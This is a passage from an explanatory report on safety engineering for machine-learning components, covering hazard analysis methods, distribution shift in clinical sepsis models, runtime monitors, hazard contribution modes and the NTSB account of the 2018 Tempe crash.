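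- an early warning system in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies
- a reinforcement-learning program in Canada that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes
- text-to-image models that artists use to draw storyboards

The researchers divided each system into three parts, covering both development and use, and drew nine control structures in total. For the sepsis system, they listed 9 unsafe control actions in preparing the data, 12 in developing the model and 12 in clinical use. For the image models, they listed 22 in preparing the data, 16 in combining the model with its safety filters and 9 in an artist's use of the result. The higher count for preparing the image data reflects how many handovers between teams they chose to examine, so it does not mean that data preparation is the most dangerous stage.

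One of the data problems they found in the sepsis project would be easy to miss in a test score. Some entries in a baby's medical record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such entries could learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion. It would score well on old records, but it is meant to raise the alarm before anyone suspects sepsis.

The analysis of the clinic depended on whether hospital policy allowed doctors to ignore the alarm. If they may ignore it, they control the decision and the alarm is feedback. If they must act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors. The software is the same in both cases, so an engineer who tested only the model would not notice the difference.

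Many of the problems with the image models came from poor communication. For example, the team responsible for safety requirements might have too many reviews and deliver its filters late, so the product team launches with old ones. Rismani and colleagues treat this as a missing or delayed feedback loop between two teams. FMEA and HAZOP can also cover late work, but neither requires a diagram of who depends on whom.

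PHASE uses the word "hazard" broadly because it draws a separate system boundary around the data team, whose product is a dataset. Its list of hazards for the sepsis project includes both late diagnosis and mislabelled training data, which is a development fault. Readers who add up the hazards from all three parts would therefore count some causes and their effects as separate dangers.

An analyst who starts from operation can still find development faults in the fourth step of STPA. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin device in operation, they listed a badly designed reward function as one of seven loss scenarios, together with poor training, a broken glucose sensor and a damaged pump. Qi and colleagues, however, say that ordinary STPA cannot identify unsafe control actions such as an incomplete reward function. Modelling development separately helps more with finding out who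 made the decision that led to a fault and what they did not know at the time.

### Arguing that each stage was done properly

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA produce lists of things that could go wrong. A regulator or customer also wants a convincing argument that the developers dealt with those problems. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, guidance on how to structure that argument.

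AMLAS has six stages, in which developers define the scope of the component's safety case, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they produce evidence and fit it into a template argument, which connects a claim to the reasons for believing it. In the data stage, for example, they have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the braking car, the claim might be that the dataset covers every condition in the operational design domain, and the evidence would include the number of images from rainy nights.

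Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS in their safety case for SMIRK. Their work shows that an outside team can follow the guidance from start to finish, at least for a small system with a narrow range of operating conditions.

A safety argument can be complete and still depend on a bad assumption. If the requirements leave out wheelchair users, the developers can still show that the data match the requirements exactly. A HAZOP team that applies the guide word "part of" to the definition of a pedestrian is more likely to notice the gap. The approaches therefore complement each other. Schmitt and colleagues intend a completed ML FMEA to serve as evidence in a safety case.

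ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety analysis of the dataset as part of the dataset's life cycle. Analysts consider how the data could fall short, how each shortcoming could lead to an unsafe output, and what the developers should require of the data. For the braking car, they might start with missing boxes around distant people, which could train the detector to ignore distant people and so make the car brake late. They might then require a second person to label a sample of small figures independently. Schmitt and colleagues complain that the standards call for systematic analysis of machine learning without prescribing specific techniques. A developer could use the ML FMEA or a HAZOP for this analysis.

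### How good is the evidence?

The authors of the adapted methods did most of the testing themselves.

| Method | What they tried it on | Who did the analysis | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML FMEA | Example rows, with a full trial left to future work | Its authors | None |
| HILLS | An underwater vehicle's docking system | Its authors | None |
| DeepSTPA | Emergency braking and an underwater vehicle's object detector | Its authors | "High", with no hours |
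| PHASE | Sepsis warnings, insulin doses and image models | Its lead author, with advice from experts | Meetings and interviews, with no total hours |

None of these papers reports that a method reduced accidents or measures whether it reduced the number of faults in a finished component. The insulin program was still at the research stage when Rismani and colleagues analysed it, and the sepsis system was running without doctors acting on its predictions, so neither had a record in ordinary use to compare with the analysis.

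A list of unsafe control actions shows that analysts can produce findings, but not how many serious faults they missed or how many of the entries would never matter. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest having several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They refined PHASE by teaching it to graduate students and presenting it in workshops, which tested whether people could follow the instructions more than whether the findings were correct.

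Other industries provide some indirect support. Rismani and colleagues say that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents and failures in fields such as medical devices and aerospace. However, those fields also have regulators, accident investigators and strict testing, so it is hard to say how much hazard analysis contributed, let alone how much a version adapted for machine learning would.

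Researchers could test the methods more directly, without waiting for accidents, by planting known faults in a project and asking separate teams to analyse it with different methods. The faults could include mislabelled images, a missing condition or a wrong threshold. Counting the faults each team found and the hours it spent would be more informative than a table in which a method's developers rate it "comprehensive".

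### Are the methods too slow?

The clearest figure for how long such analyses take comes from *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to three stages in the development and use of text-to-image models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours in total. This excludes the co-authors' reviews and the time spent gathering information, which included hour-long interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with 15 artists. Rismani and colleagues say that they did not carry out a full analysis.

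For a car company, 72 hours is not much time. Drawing and checking 10,000 boxes with the careful procedure described earlier would take almost nine times as long. But software companies may change a model every few weeks, and Rismani and colleagues want teams to update a PHASE analysis as the product changes, especially when the control structure changes.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They introduced FMEA and STPA and asked for first reactions. They concluded that the methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast-paced culture. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and the interviews covered people's expectations of the methods, not the results of adopting them. An earlier study of eight practitioners, which they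 cite, had also found that the pace of development and a lack of incentives were obstacles.

The objection is strongest when a small safety team has to review everything. PHASE's analysis of the image models included a safety team that was too busy to deliver its requirements on time, and another lengthy procedure could make the delays worse. The objection is weaker for a product such as the braking car, which takes years to develop and can kill people. Its makers can do most of the analysis while they are still writing the requirements, when changing the definition of a pedestrian takes almost no work.

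Some researchers hope that language models will reduce the work STPA requires. The survey behind DeepSTPA includes a 2023 paper on using ChatGPT for STPA. In a 2025 position paper, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner proposed using language models to automate parts of a modified STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. They expect this to save time and make developers less dependent on experienced safety engineers. They illustrate the idea with an example, but this is not enough to show that it produces better or faster analyses in practice.

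A language model could quickly combine every control action in the braking car with the four ways it could be unsafe. Someone would still have to check the results, and a long list of plausible entries might take longer to check than a short one written by an expert. The results would also depend on the project information given to the model. If that information did not include the fact that the recording drives ended in March, the model could suggest that the dataset might lack rainy nights but could not confirm it.

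## Problems that arise in operation

Even a flawless development process could not stop a lens from clouding over, a winter from being unusually wet or a driver from looking at a phone. Some of these problems are new faults, such as the clouded lens. Others, such as the wet winter, make an existing weakness matter more. (Whether the makers should have foreseen the wet winter, which would point to a development fault, is a separate question.)

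Engineers describing an operational problem need to know how often the system meets it, how quickly it begins, whether anything can detect it and how much time is left to react. The entries below are invented examples for the braking car.

| Problem | How often | Onset | Can the car detect it? | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog, which the makers excluded | A few days a year | Minutes | Usually | Minutes, or none in a sudden fog bank |
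| An unusually wet winter | Every night it rains | Weeks | It can count wet nights, but not the people it misses | Weeks |
| A pedestrian missed in dry daylight | 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | Immediate | Rarely | About 1.5 seconds |
| A clouding lens | Every drive, once it starts | Months | Yes, by comparing new images with old ones | Months |
| A memory fault that alters a parameter | Very rarely | Immediate | Only if something checks the memory | Until the next affected pedestrian |
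| A pattern that hides pedestrians | Whenever an attacker chooses | Immediate | Rarely | Seconds |
| A driver who has stopped watching the road | More often as trust in the car grows | Weeks | Only if something watches the driver | Seconds |

How quickly a problem appears and how much time there is to react largely determine who or what can respond. A mechanic can deal with the lens at the next service, but only the radar or the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian 15 metres ahead.

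### Leaving the operational design domain

A car can leave its operational design domain because conditions change, for example when rain becomes heavier than its designers allowed for, or because someone takes it somewhere it wasn't designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK. That car would be outside its domain on every drive, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ.

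The detector may still work outside its domain, for example by finding pedestrians well in light snow. But its makers have no evidence that it does, because their safety claims cover only the conditions they listed.

The time left to react depends on how suddenly the car leaves the conditions its automatic braking was designed for. Suppose the makers require visibility of at least 100 metres. If fog thickens over ten minutes, the car can warn the driver that automatic braking is about to switch off. But if the car rounds a bend into a fog bank, the driver loses the system without warning, just when pedestrians are hardest to see.

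### Distribution shift

The mix of inputs can also change while the car stays within its domain. A distribution shift is a difference between the data encountered in operation and the data used for training and testing. To define the main types, let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x.

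- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The car meets more rainy nights, but a person in the rain is still a person.
- In a prior shift, which Hodge and colleagues call a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. The car moves from the motorway to the city, where more images contain pedestrians, but pedestrians look as they did before.
- In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. The makers decide that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians, so some familiar images need a different answer.

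A covariate shift can raise the detector's miss rate without any change to the detector. With rainy nights at 2% of encounters, it misses 0.138% of pedestrians. If rainy nights rise to 8%, the rate becomes

0.92 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.00252,

or 0.252%, about 1 in 397. More generally, if w is the share of rainy nights, the miss rate is 0.001 + 0.019w. It passes the limit of 1 in 500 when w reaches about 5.3%, so the makers can work out in advance how much rain the car can take before it stops meeting its requirement.

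The makers can notice this shift more easily by tracking how many pedestrians their cars meet on rainy nights than by counting misses. If the cars meet 10,000 pedestrians a month, the number met on rainy nights rises from 200 to 800. The makers can estimate this from the cars' clocks and windscreen wipers, without knowing whom the detector missed. The expected number of misses rises from 14 to 25, but few pedestrians report a miss unless the car hits them.

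Conditions that were rare in testing can also be common from the first day of use. Kroll and Berzins describe a targeting system tested on land in a temperate zone and then used at sea or near deserts, where dust clouds are much more frequent.

A prior shift affects how far people can trust an alarm. Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian but also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes. In a city where a tenth of scenes contain a pedestrian, 10,000 scenes produce 1,000 correct alarms and 9 false ones. On a motorway where only 1 scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, they produce 10 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about half of the alarms are false.

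A concept shift is the hardest type to spot from inputs, because the inputs look the same as before. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines, which can change how a patient's data relate to the outcome. (Terms vary here too. Kroll and Berzins use "concept drift" for any change in the world that leaves a model out of date.)

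Shifts can be sudden or slow. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around an agricultural robot. In hospitals, a new scanner can change every image from one day to the next. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions have no lasting way to monitor their models, which may stay in use while their performance declines unnoticed.

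### A sepsis model at new hospitals

In 2018, the US health software company Epic released a model that estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers tested it, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Unfamiliar patients were probably only part of the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poorly chosen outcome labels and the use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed. Like some of the records in the Dutch sepsis project, antibiotic orders can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Both choices would be development faults that Epic's own tests did not expose.

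Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using scores the models had produced in real time. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own past patients, so the comparison does not separate the effect of local tuning from that of a better model.

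Performance still varied between sites. Both versions give each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds met the criteria for sepsis.

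*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that the AUCs of Epic's prediction tools were lower and more variable in outside studies than in Epic's own figures. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

### Four medical systems that nobody changed

The sepsis studies compare hospitals. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, instead followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they entered use. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time.

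The study measured both AUC, which depends only on ranking, and calibration, or how accurate a model's predicted risks are. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| System | AUC before use | AUC from month 6 | Slope before use | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients about to deteriorate | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
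| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 0.71, taken alone, means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 11%. If staff act on everyone above a fixed risk, they will act on the wrong number of patients even when the ranking is good. In the first six months, system A's AUC fell by only 0.01 but its slope fell to 0.88, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have noticed the miscalibration late.

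The decline in calibration was linked more closely to changes in how staff and computers handled the data than to changes in the patients. In systems A and B, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly missing when the model made its prediction. The hospital could see this immediately, but had to wait up to eight weeks for system C's confirmed diagnoses. Missing inputs are therefore a useful early warning, even if they did not cause all of the decline.

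The evidence comes from one author at one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Some of the apparent drift may have come from successful treatment. If a model predicts that a patient will soon deteriorate and staff prevent this, the records will suggest that the model overestimated the risk.

Performance decline is common in other studies but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, and cautions that this figure does not predict what share of pathology tools will get worse. Hospitals also have little guidance on what to do about decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that many experts recommend monitoring but that standards for when to act, how often to check and how to respond remain incomplete.

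### Errors on ordinary inputs

A detector can also miss a pedestrian when operating conditions have not shifted. Rainy nights make up 2% of the braking car's encounters with pedestrians, and most of its misses happen in dry daylight because it meets so many people then. These errors are usually functional insufficiencies.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish two causes of errors inside a system's domain. A traffic sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Alternatively, the images may be adequate, but the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happens to ignore that sign. Collecting more images is the obvious remedy in the first case but may not help in the second.

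A missed detection is hard to notice in operation when it persists across frames. If a car's object detector reports a woman in four frames, misses her in the fifth and detects her again in the sixth, the car's software can infer that the fifth was a mistake. If the detector never reports her, the software has no earlier detection to compare with, so another sensor has to detect her or the driver has to notice her.

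### Worn sensors and faulty chips

A camera can deteriorate long before it stops working. Hodge and colleagues list cameras that produce blurred images and sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate. Such faults amount to a covariate shift for the detector, because the images change even when the street stays the same. They also list a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit, which is a development fault even though its effect resembles a change in the weather.

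Hardware can also store or calculate a wrong value without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. A program that receives an impossible value may crash, which reveals the problem, but an object detector will usually turn the wrong value into a plausible-looking list of bounding boxes.

The effect depends partly on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits. If the parameter is 0.5, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An enormous value may produce obviously wrong output, while a moderate change could make the detector slightly worse at finding faint figures. If the developers have compressed the parameters to 8 bits, covering values from −1 to 1, flipping one bit changes a parameter by at most about 1.

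An altered parameter stays wrong until the model is reloaded, but an error in one calculation may affect only one frame. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit. The car can also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the parameters, and compare it with the checksum of the original parameters. A checksum would not reveal a faulty arithmetic circuit, but the car could look for one by running the detector on a stored image whose correct output is known.

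After an accident in which a detector missed a pedestrian, an investigator can run the detector on the recorded image using another computer. If it misses the pedestrian again, the cause is probably in the model or the image. If it finds the pedestrian, the original hardware may have been at fault.

### Deliberately altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input very close to one that a model handles correctly, but for which the model gives a different answer. Someone can create one on purpose, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. Kroll and Berzins reported in 2022 that every known defence had failed at some point, although a recent advance had helped.

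Ordinary failure rates are a poor guide to the danger of deliberate attacks because they depend on how often each input occurs by chance. A pattern that stops a car's vision system from detecting pedestrians might never appear in a billion miles of normal driving, but an attacker can put it beside a busy crossing, where every passing car with that system will encounter it.

### Drivers and operators

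Designers often count on a person to catch a component's mistakes. Kroll and Berzins argue that supervising a system that usually works is monotonous, so people stop paying attention. They also argue that people lose skill because they rarely practise the task. When the system hands back control, the person supervising it may not know what is happening or what to do.

In the braking car, over-reliance can cancel most of the benefit of having both a driver and a detector. Suppose an attentive driver overlooks 1 pedestrian in 100 and the detector misses 1 in 725. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1 pedestrian in 72,500. If the driver comes to rely on the car and overlooks 1 in 5, both miss 1 in 3,625, which is twenty times as many, although the detector is unchanged. The true rate is probably higher, because dark coats on wet nights are hard for both to see, so their mistakes are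 not fully independent.

People can also misunderstand what an automated system is doing, a problem called mode confusion. Kroll and Berzins describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic. After an air speed sensor failed, the autopilot disengaged and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer limited the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The pilot raised the nose too far. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles, so lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again.

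On the warship USS *John S. McCain*, the crew did not realise that the controls for its two propellers were no longer linked. They tried to slow down, turned the ship by mistake and collided with a tanker, and ten people died. The accident did not involve a trained component, but a driver who wrongly believes that automatic braking is on could make the same kind of error. Kroll and Berzins think that training can reduce mode confusion, but not complacency.

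People learn to ignore alarms when too many are false. Before a fatal train collision in Washington, DC, in 2009, the control system alerted dispatchers to a faulty track circuit at the site, but they were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week. Hospital staff could face a similar problem with Epic's newer sepsis model. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts, and tested how an eight-hour silence would affect the total number.

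### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor watches a component while it operates and rejects suspect results. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors for trained components into three kinds according to what they watch:

- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is in the conditions its makers intended. It often uses rules and additional sensors, so engineers can verify it much like other software. The braking car's monitor might switch the system off when visibility falls below 100 metres.
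- An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data. It might reject a camera image that is much darker than almost all of the training images, even if the makers meant the car to work in such darkness.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model itself is making a mistake. It examines the model's internal values or its output, such as a low confidence score or a pedestrian who vanishes for one frame.

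Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for methods that examine only the inputs. They object to its common use for methods that examine the model's internal values, because an unusual value could come from an unfamiliar input or from a model that has processed a familiar one incorrectly.

Development faults are hard to catch by monitoring inputs because they lie in the model, and Dario and colleagues say that most of them do not correspond to any recognisable set of images. By contrast, an aircraft outside its permitted approach path shows up in its position data, so a monitor can have a rule for it. Development faults are hardest to catch when the images are within the domain and resemble the training data. If the training data has too few rainy-night images, a monitor can check for darkness and rain, but the pedestrians the detector misses in daylight may have nothing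 visible in common.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images were synthetic, made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept the 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images that met their definition of the operational design domain. They trained a small detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways.

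The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within a normal landing approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, quantity of edges and randomness, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor compared values near the end of the network with those recorded during correct detections. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

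These are the results per 1,000 test images:

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, although about a quarter of the individual catches overlapped.

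Together, the three monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Of the 592 they accepted, 105 (18%) were errors, compared with 20% without a monitor. Rejecting 408 images at random would have stopped about 82 errors, not far below the 97 the monitors stopped. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance on its own. It stopped 40 errors by rejecting 106 images, while rejecting 106 at random would have stopped about 21.

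This comparison slightly undervalues the domain monitor, which is meant to reject conditions in which nobody has shown that the detector works, even if it does work there. But a pilot who loses runway detection in two out of five images may well switch the system off.

In a second test, the researchers damaged the images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. They left the position data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the damage. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught only about 1 error in 17.

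The out-of-distribution monitor was less effective in some conditions. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those errors. The four properties it measured evidently did not reflect that kind of damage well. With the lightest noise, the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them.

Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple monitors, and better ones might raise fewer false alarms. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results for safety-critical use. They also recommend checking for unfamiliar inputs before running the model, since damaged images can disrupt the internal values that a model-scope monitor relies on.

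### Out-of-distribution detection as safety evidence

Hodge and colleagues reviewed methods for out-of-distribution detection, in the broader sense of the term, for every stage of a system's life. They consider detection vital for autonomous systems and suggest that developers set measurable requirements for it, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. An alert can bring in a human operator, start a safe fallback or prompt developers to revise their safety case.

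A good score at detecting unfamiliar data does not prove that a system is safe. Some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", but a system can cope with a new situation and fail in a familiar one. For instance, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should not need to stop because a ceiling is black. An ideal detector would ignore differences that do not matter to the task. Most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the AI component, but not how those effects carry through to the whole system.

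A detector's scores depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. The detector may easily reject a photograph of a kitchen but accept a street scene that differs from the training data in one dangerous detail. For large pre-trained models, the training data may also include the supposedly unfamiliar examples.

Development faults can also affect a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a study of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced overall performance. Many of the methods could not tell familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. If the braking car's makers build the monitor from the same badly labelled images as the pedestrian detector, the monitor may therefore be least reliable when the pedestrian detector makes mistakes.

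A monitor's speed also matters. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer consider the longest time they could take. While a monitor runs for 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 of the 15 metres it has to stop in.

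## Tracing a hazardous output to its causes

After an accident, an analyst may have a good record of the AI component's output and what the car then did. The causes are decisions about data, design and staffing that people may have made years earlier. To find them, the analyst works out how the output contributed to the hazard, and then what made that output possible.

### Four hazard contribution modes

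In 2020, Smith and colleagues classified the ways a trained component's output can lead a system into a hazard. They defined four "hazard contribution modes" by asking whether the performance was expected and whether the output was accurate.

Performance is expected if the component does at least as well in use as it did in validation on the inputs that the requirements cover. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated the output and validation did not reveal it. An output is accurate if it is close enough to the right answer or, where there is no right answer, to the best action according to the training objective. Accuracy in this sense applies to a single output, unlike a detector's accuracy score, which covers many.

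| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Possible cause in development |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance to a lane marking that roadworkers have removed, and the car leaves its lane | The training data had no temporary or removed markings |
| Expected with error | On an ordinary road, sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts over it | Nobody allowed for the effect of those errors on safety |
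| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, but the aircraft coming head-on banks right | Training and testing covered too few kinds of encounter |
| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Testing missed a rare combination of conditions |

In the third example, the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so the aircraft that banks left turns into the path of the other. The component was trained with reinforcement learning, and banking left had been a good choice in other encounters.

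Analysts can easily overlook the accurate modes in an FMEA because the component has not failed. The lane-keeping component, for example, correctly measured the distance to the wrong line. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest using the modes alongside FMEA.

Whether an output is "expected" depends on what the testers measured, so the mode describes what the developers knew as well as what the component did. The makers of the hypothetical braking car know that their detector misses 1 in 50 pedestrians on rainy nights, so such a miss is "expected, with error". If they had measured only the overall rate of 1 in 725, the same miss could count as unexpected.

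### Accurate, acceptable and safe

Smith and colleagues compare an output with three separate limits, so it can count as accurate and still be unsafe. The accuracy bounds set how close to the right answer an output must be to count as accurate. The requirement sets how much error is acceptable in operation, and an output outside it has failed. The safety threshold is the error beyond which the system can enter a hazardous state. Engineers derive this threshold from the safety limits of the whole system by working out the component's share.

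Suppose the braking car estimates its distance from a pedestrian and brakes when the estimate reaches 15 metres. If the estimate is *e* metres too long, the car brakes when the pedestrian is actually 15 − *e* metres away. It needs 13 metres to stop on a dry road and 14.7 on a wet one, so the largest safe overestimate is 2 metres on the dry road and 0.3 on the wet one. The makers call an estimate accurate if it is within 0.5 metres, and their requirement allows an error of 1.5 metres.

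| Overestimate | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| 0.4 m | Yes | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 1.0 m | No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 1.8 m | No | No | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2.5 m | No | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |

On the wet road, an overestimate of 0.4 metres is accurate enough to meet the requirement, but the car cannot stop in time. Testing the component against its requirement would not reveal the problem, because the requirement is wrong for wet roads. An overestimate of 1.8 metres on the dry road is a failure, though it endangers nobody. An analyst who looked only for failures would therefore investigate the dry-road output and miss the hazard on the wet road.

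Smith and colleagues simplify the limits in a similar way and note that classification may need more complicated boundaries than a range of acceptable errors. For example, the error of missing a pedestrian can't be measured in metres.

### Preventing the expected, recovering from the unexpected

Smith and colleagues think that prevention during development can largely deal with the expected modes, because developers can prepare for conditions they know about. For instance, they can add removed lane markings to the training and test data, or change the training objective to penalise outputs that would be dangerous in those conditions. For outputs with error, they can derive a safety threshold and test against it, because a component can score well on average and still make a dangerous mistake.

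The unexpected modes come from misconceptions about the environment or the system. Smith and colleagues suggest distribution shift and insufficient validation as particular causes. A better description of the operating conditions would help, but developers can't collect examples of a situation nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues therefore expect that managing these modes will depend more on detection and recovery during use. A monitor can reject outputs that exceed a safety limit, a fallback can disconnect the component, and a second component with a different design can reveal a mistake when its output differs from the first's.

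Some of these safeguards need foresight too. A monitor could forbid a left turn in a head-on encounter only if somebody had anticipated such encounters, and then the team could also have trained the component on them. Two different designs may produce different outputs in a situation that neither team considered, unless both mishandle it in the same way. The division between prevention and recovery is plausible, but Smith and colleagues argue for it with examples and do not measure how well it works.

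Smith and colleagues also say that their account of the modes and causes is incomplete. The causes overlap, so identifying the mode does not identify the cause. Poor sampling of the training data, for example, could lead to any of the four modes. Remedies can also cause problems, since a more varied dataset may prevent training from settling on a solution. The most serious limit for an accident investigator is that the analysis leaves out interactions between components, because a component's contribution often depends on them.

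### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system it was still developing. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

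| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
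| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System recognises an emergency and holds back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

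The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to detect that she was moving across the road. It therefore treated her as stationary until it had tracked her under the new classification. If it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it then expected her to travel along the lane with the traffic.

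The designers also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system might still have predicted her path from her observed speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay for fear that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was meant to check the danger while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Because hard braking could not prevent it, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

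The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car's braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

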